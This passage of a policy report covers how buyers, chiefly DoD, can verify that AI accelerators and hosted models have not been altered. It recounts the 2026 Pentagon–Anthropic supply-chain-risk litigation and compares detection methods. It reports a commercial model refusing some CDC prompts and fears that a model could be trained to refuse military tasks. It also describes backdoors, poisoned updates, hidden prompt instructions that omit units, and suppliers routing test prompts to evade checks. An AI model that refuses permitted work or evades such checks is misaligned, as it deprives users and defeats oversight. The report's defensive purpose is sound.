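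### A separate processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would move some of the checking out of the accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a separate guarantee processor that monitors how the accelerator is used and enforces agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The processor's design would be open to inspection, and its rules could change later under agreed procedures.

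For a distrustful buyer, the main advantage is that a small processor is easier to examine than a huge accelerator. A different company could make it, perhaps with an older process that microscopes can check reliably. However, H100-class GPUs can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with each other, and a processor that inspected all of that traffic might need newer technology.

In 2026 this was still a research proposal, and no major commercial accelerator was known to include the full system. The guarantee processor would leave the inside of the accelerator unverified. It could block connections the buyer hadn't approved, but it might not detect a command hidden in ordinary data, and it couldn't stop the accelerator from shutting itself down on a preset date.

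The proposal also creates a new version of the problem in the H20 dispute, because a processor that can enforce rules by stopping an accelerator is a kind of off switch. NVIDIA objects to such controls because a single flaw could disable many machines. Petrie and colleagues propose making the mechanism open and limiting who can change its rules. Whether that would satisfy a foreign army probably depends on whether it can veto those changes.

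An army that needs protection now could keep a second server with accelerators from another company. It could run a sample of requests on both servers and investigate any differences too large to come from rounding. The two companies' accelerators are unlikely to have the same backdoor, and if one server shut down, the army could keep working on the other.

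## The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute and models that can change after purchase

China suspected that NVIDIA could turn off chips it had already sold. In March 2026, DoD made a similar accusation against an American supplier when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that the company could disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. The resulting lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public record of who can change a military AI model after delivery.

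### The contract dispute and the two designations

DoD had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. DoD demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

Whether a supplier should be able to set such limits is a policy question, separate from whether it can change the model, since a contract term doesn't alter the weights. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on DoD's systems.

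On March 3, Hegseth designated the company under two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product such as software, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

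Under both laws, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

### Access to a deployed model

DoD's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government said that Anthropic might act if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed.

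Michael's distrust arose partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a DoD software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic says its staff can't log in to change a model or shut it down once it is running on a classified DoD network. The model is also static, so it can't drift. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and DoD and the cloud companies test each new model before DoD approves it.

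In the California case, the government stopped relying on the claim about live access. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. In a separate case in Washington, according to Anthropic's brief, Michael still listed ways to affect a model after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that only DoD could give those engineers access and that they would work under DoD supervision.

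The evidence that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model is a declaration by the head of its public sector business. The government didn't rebut the declaration in the California case, and the court found it sufficient, but it isn't a technical inspection. DoD could do that inspection itself, since it can find out who can log in to its own classified systems.

Both sides accept that Anthropic decides what goes into each new version. DoD's evaluators test a new version on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. This testing would probably expose a model that refused many military tasks. As the TrojAI results suggest, it could miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, whichever company made the model.

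### Two courts and two definitions

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the § 3252 designation. She ruled that the law is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that many defense suppliers could use updates to add unwanted functions without detection. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was its distrust of the company. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

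In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews § 4713 designations, left the designation in force while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). The judges noted that DoD relied on Anthropic for regular updates and told both sides to explain how the company could affect its models before or after delivery.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, and held that § 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that DoD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

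The majority also responded to Anthropic's point about the kill switch that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that DoD can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of limits on use.

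The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly altered or disabled a DoD model. National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could also cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software developer's ability to send updates or a hosting company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. If that is right, a buyer can learn little from the label alone about how much control a particular supplier has.

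Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December, so the § 4713 designation remains in force.

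### Control under three arrangements

The weights are only one of the things that determine how a model behaves. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each user's message. Filters are separate programs that check prompts or answers and can block them. Contracts differ, but control is usually divided roughly as follows:

| | Weights held by the buyer | Weights run by a cloud company on a classified network | Hosted model on the supplier's machines |
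| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the weights | The buyer's administrators | The cloud company's staff, normally with DoD's approval | The supplier |
| Who can change the system prompt | The buyer or its integrator | DoD, the contractor that built the application, or the cloud company | The supplier, and the buyer for its own instructions |
| Who can change the filters | The buyer or its integrator | The contractor or the cloud company | The supplier |
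| Evidence of a change | A different hash, and the buyer's own logs | A different hash, if DoD can compute it, and the cloud company's logs | The supplier's notice, or different answers |

The imagined headquarters is in the first column. Nobody outside can reach its server, so changes have to arrive by courier or come from someone in the building. The technicians should hash the system prompt and the filters as well as the weights, because one new sentence in the prompt could make the model leave certain units out of its summaries without changing the hash of the weights.

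Claude Gov is in the second column. Anthropic's lack of access removes one possible source of tampering, but the cloud company's staff run the machines and may be able to replace files. DoD should therefore get the right to compute the hashes itself. Claude Gov also has a monitoring program that scores prompts for risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the program can't block anything or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

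With a hosted model, the supplier can change everything in the table without sending the buyer a file, and can also end the service. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The CDC wanted this change, but a supplier could make an unwanted one just as easily.

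A buyer that holds the weights can decline an update, but its model will then fall behind newer ones, which was the D.C. majority's concern. It can reduce the risk of updating by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and keeping the old one in case it needs to switch back.

### Comparing a hosted model's answers

A buyer can test whether a hosted model still behaves like the one it evaluated. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical method in which the buyer collects answers to the same prompts from the hosted model and a trusted reference, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

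Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The reference model outputs "truck" 70% of the time and "tank" 30%, while the hosted model returns each half the time. The test squares the difference for each word and adds the results, which gives (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08. Two identical models would score 0 if the buyer could collect unlimited answers. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which the tokens match.

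Small samples differ by chance even when the model hasn't changed. The program therefore mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times and scores each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the original split, the program reports a difference.

With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, including compression and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models because their answers didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a company may compress a model to save money.

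Sampling 10 answers to each of 100 prompts would take 1,000 requests, which DoD could easily run every week. But a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut that chance to about 5%, though the test would then need more answers to detect the same changes.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three companies that resell access to commercial models. One reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed from those of the official services on two sets of questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

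That study used the official service as its reference, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a change by the supplier. To detect such a change, DoD would have to save a large set of answers during its original evaluation, along with the system prompt and settings, and use those answers as the reference.

The test will also almost certainly miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prompts, and it may miss a new system prompt that affects only one subject. A dishonest supplier that recognized the test prompts could send them to the original model and everything else to a substitute, so DoD should keep the prompts secret and mix them with ordinary work.

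### Recomputing a sample of answers

A buyer with a trusted copy of the weights can check whether individual answers came from those weights. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the supplier reveals the seed, the buyer can run the same prompt on the trusted copy and predict nearly every token. Rounding differences between machines will change a few tokens, but only where two candidates should have had almost equal scores.

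Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how far each token is from the one the checker expected. Within 300 tokens of output, it distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly (ROC-AUC above 0.999). A variant, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens, but the supplier has to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, also uses such fingerprints. In its developers' tests, it detected every changed model, prompt and precision setting, with no false alarms.

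The main advantage over Model Equality Testing is that the checker can choose from real requests after the supplier has answered them, so the supplier can't use the original model only for the test. If a substitute wrote 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute. If it wrote only one answer in a million, the chance would be 0.03%.

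The checker also needs the full system prompt, because a hidden instruction would make an honest answer look wrong. Recomputing can't reveal a backdoor already in the reference weights, since both copies would behave the same. It also doesn't show whether a filter blocked a request before it reached the model.

The biggest obstacle is access to the weights, which companies that sell hosted models rarely give to customers. A cleared laboratory could hold a copy for DoD, or DoD could recompute answers at the supplier's site on a machine that DoD staff control.

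### Attested serving

With attested serving, the hosted model runs in a protected area of the hardware, and the buyer checks a report signed by that hardware instead of checking the model's answers. For the report to cover the whole service, the software has to hash the weights, system prompt and filters before loading them. The buyer's program compares the hashes with the approved ones. It sends a prompt only if they match, using an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

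Because the buyer checks every session instead of a sample, this method can in principle catch the rare substitution that the other two would miss. It also works without giving the buyer the weights, although the buyer still needs a reason to trust the approved hash. DoD could record that hash when it evaluates the model.

The buyer can't use the report to detect changes to parts of the system it doesn't cover. If a filter runs on another machine, for example, the supplier can change it without affecting the report. The same is true of a program that decides which model receives each request, unless the buyer connects directly to the measured machine. An attacker who breaks the hardware's protection, as the TEE.fail researchers did, can forge the report. Updates to measured files also need a new approved hash, so the supplier has to announce them in advance or the buyer's program will stop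 sending prompts.

DoD could sensibly combine attestation for every session with a weekly comparison of answers. If the supplier doesn't offer attestation, DoD has to rely on comparing answers and on the supplier's promise to report changes.

### The GSA clause on model changes

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, made that promise a contract duty through clause 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It applies when the government buys a large language model, or a system in which one is a material feature, and the model will receive or produce government data.

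The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. If the model's developer decides to retire a version, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing of it and make its best efforts to provide the successor. It has 72 hours to report an incident affecting government data in the model. Emergency changes and declines in safety or performance have their own rules. These duties apply even if the contractor only resells or integrates another company's model, so it needs a contract requiring that company to tell it about changes.

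Thirty days is enough time to test a replacement before it goes live. But Legal 500's example of a material change is a new model, and a supplier might not report a new system prompt or filter, so the contract should say that these count too. Like the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the clause relies on companies to report on themselves, and output tests would give the agency a way to check.

The clause requires the contractor to permanently delete any fine-tuned weights and backups made for the government when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency that discovered a backdoor a year later would have nothing to examine. Agencies should therefore ask for a signed copy of the weights before the deletion.

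The clause covers GSA's own procurements. It would probably apply when a DoD office orders a model through a GSA contract that contains it, but not when DoD awards the contract itself under the DFARS. Legal 500 advises contractors to check each order separately, and a DoD office should do the same. DoD could copy the notice periods into its own contracts without waiting for the Section 1513 framework.
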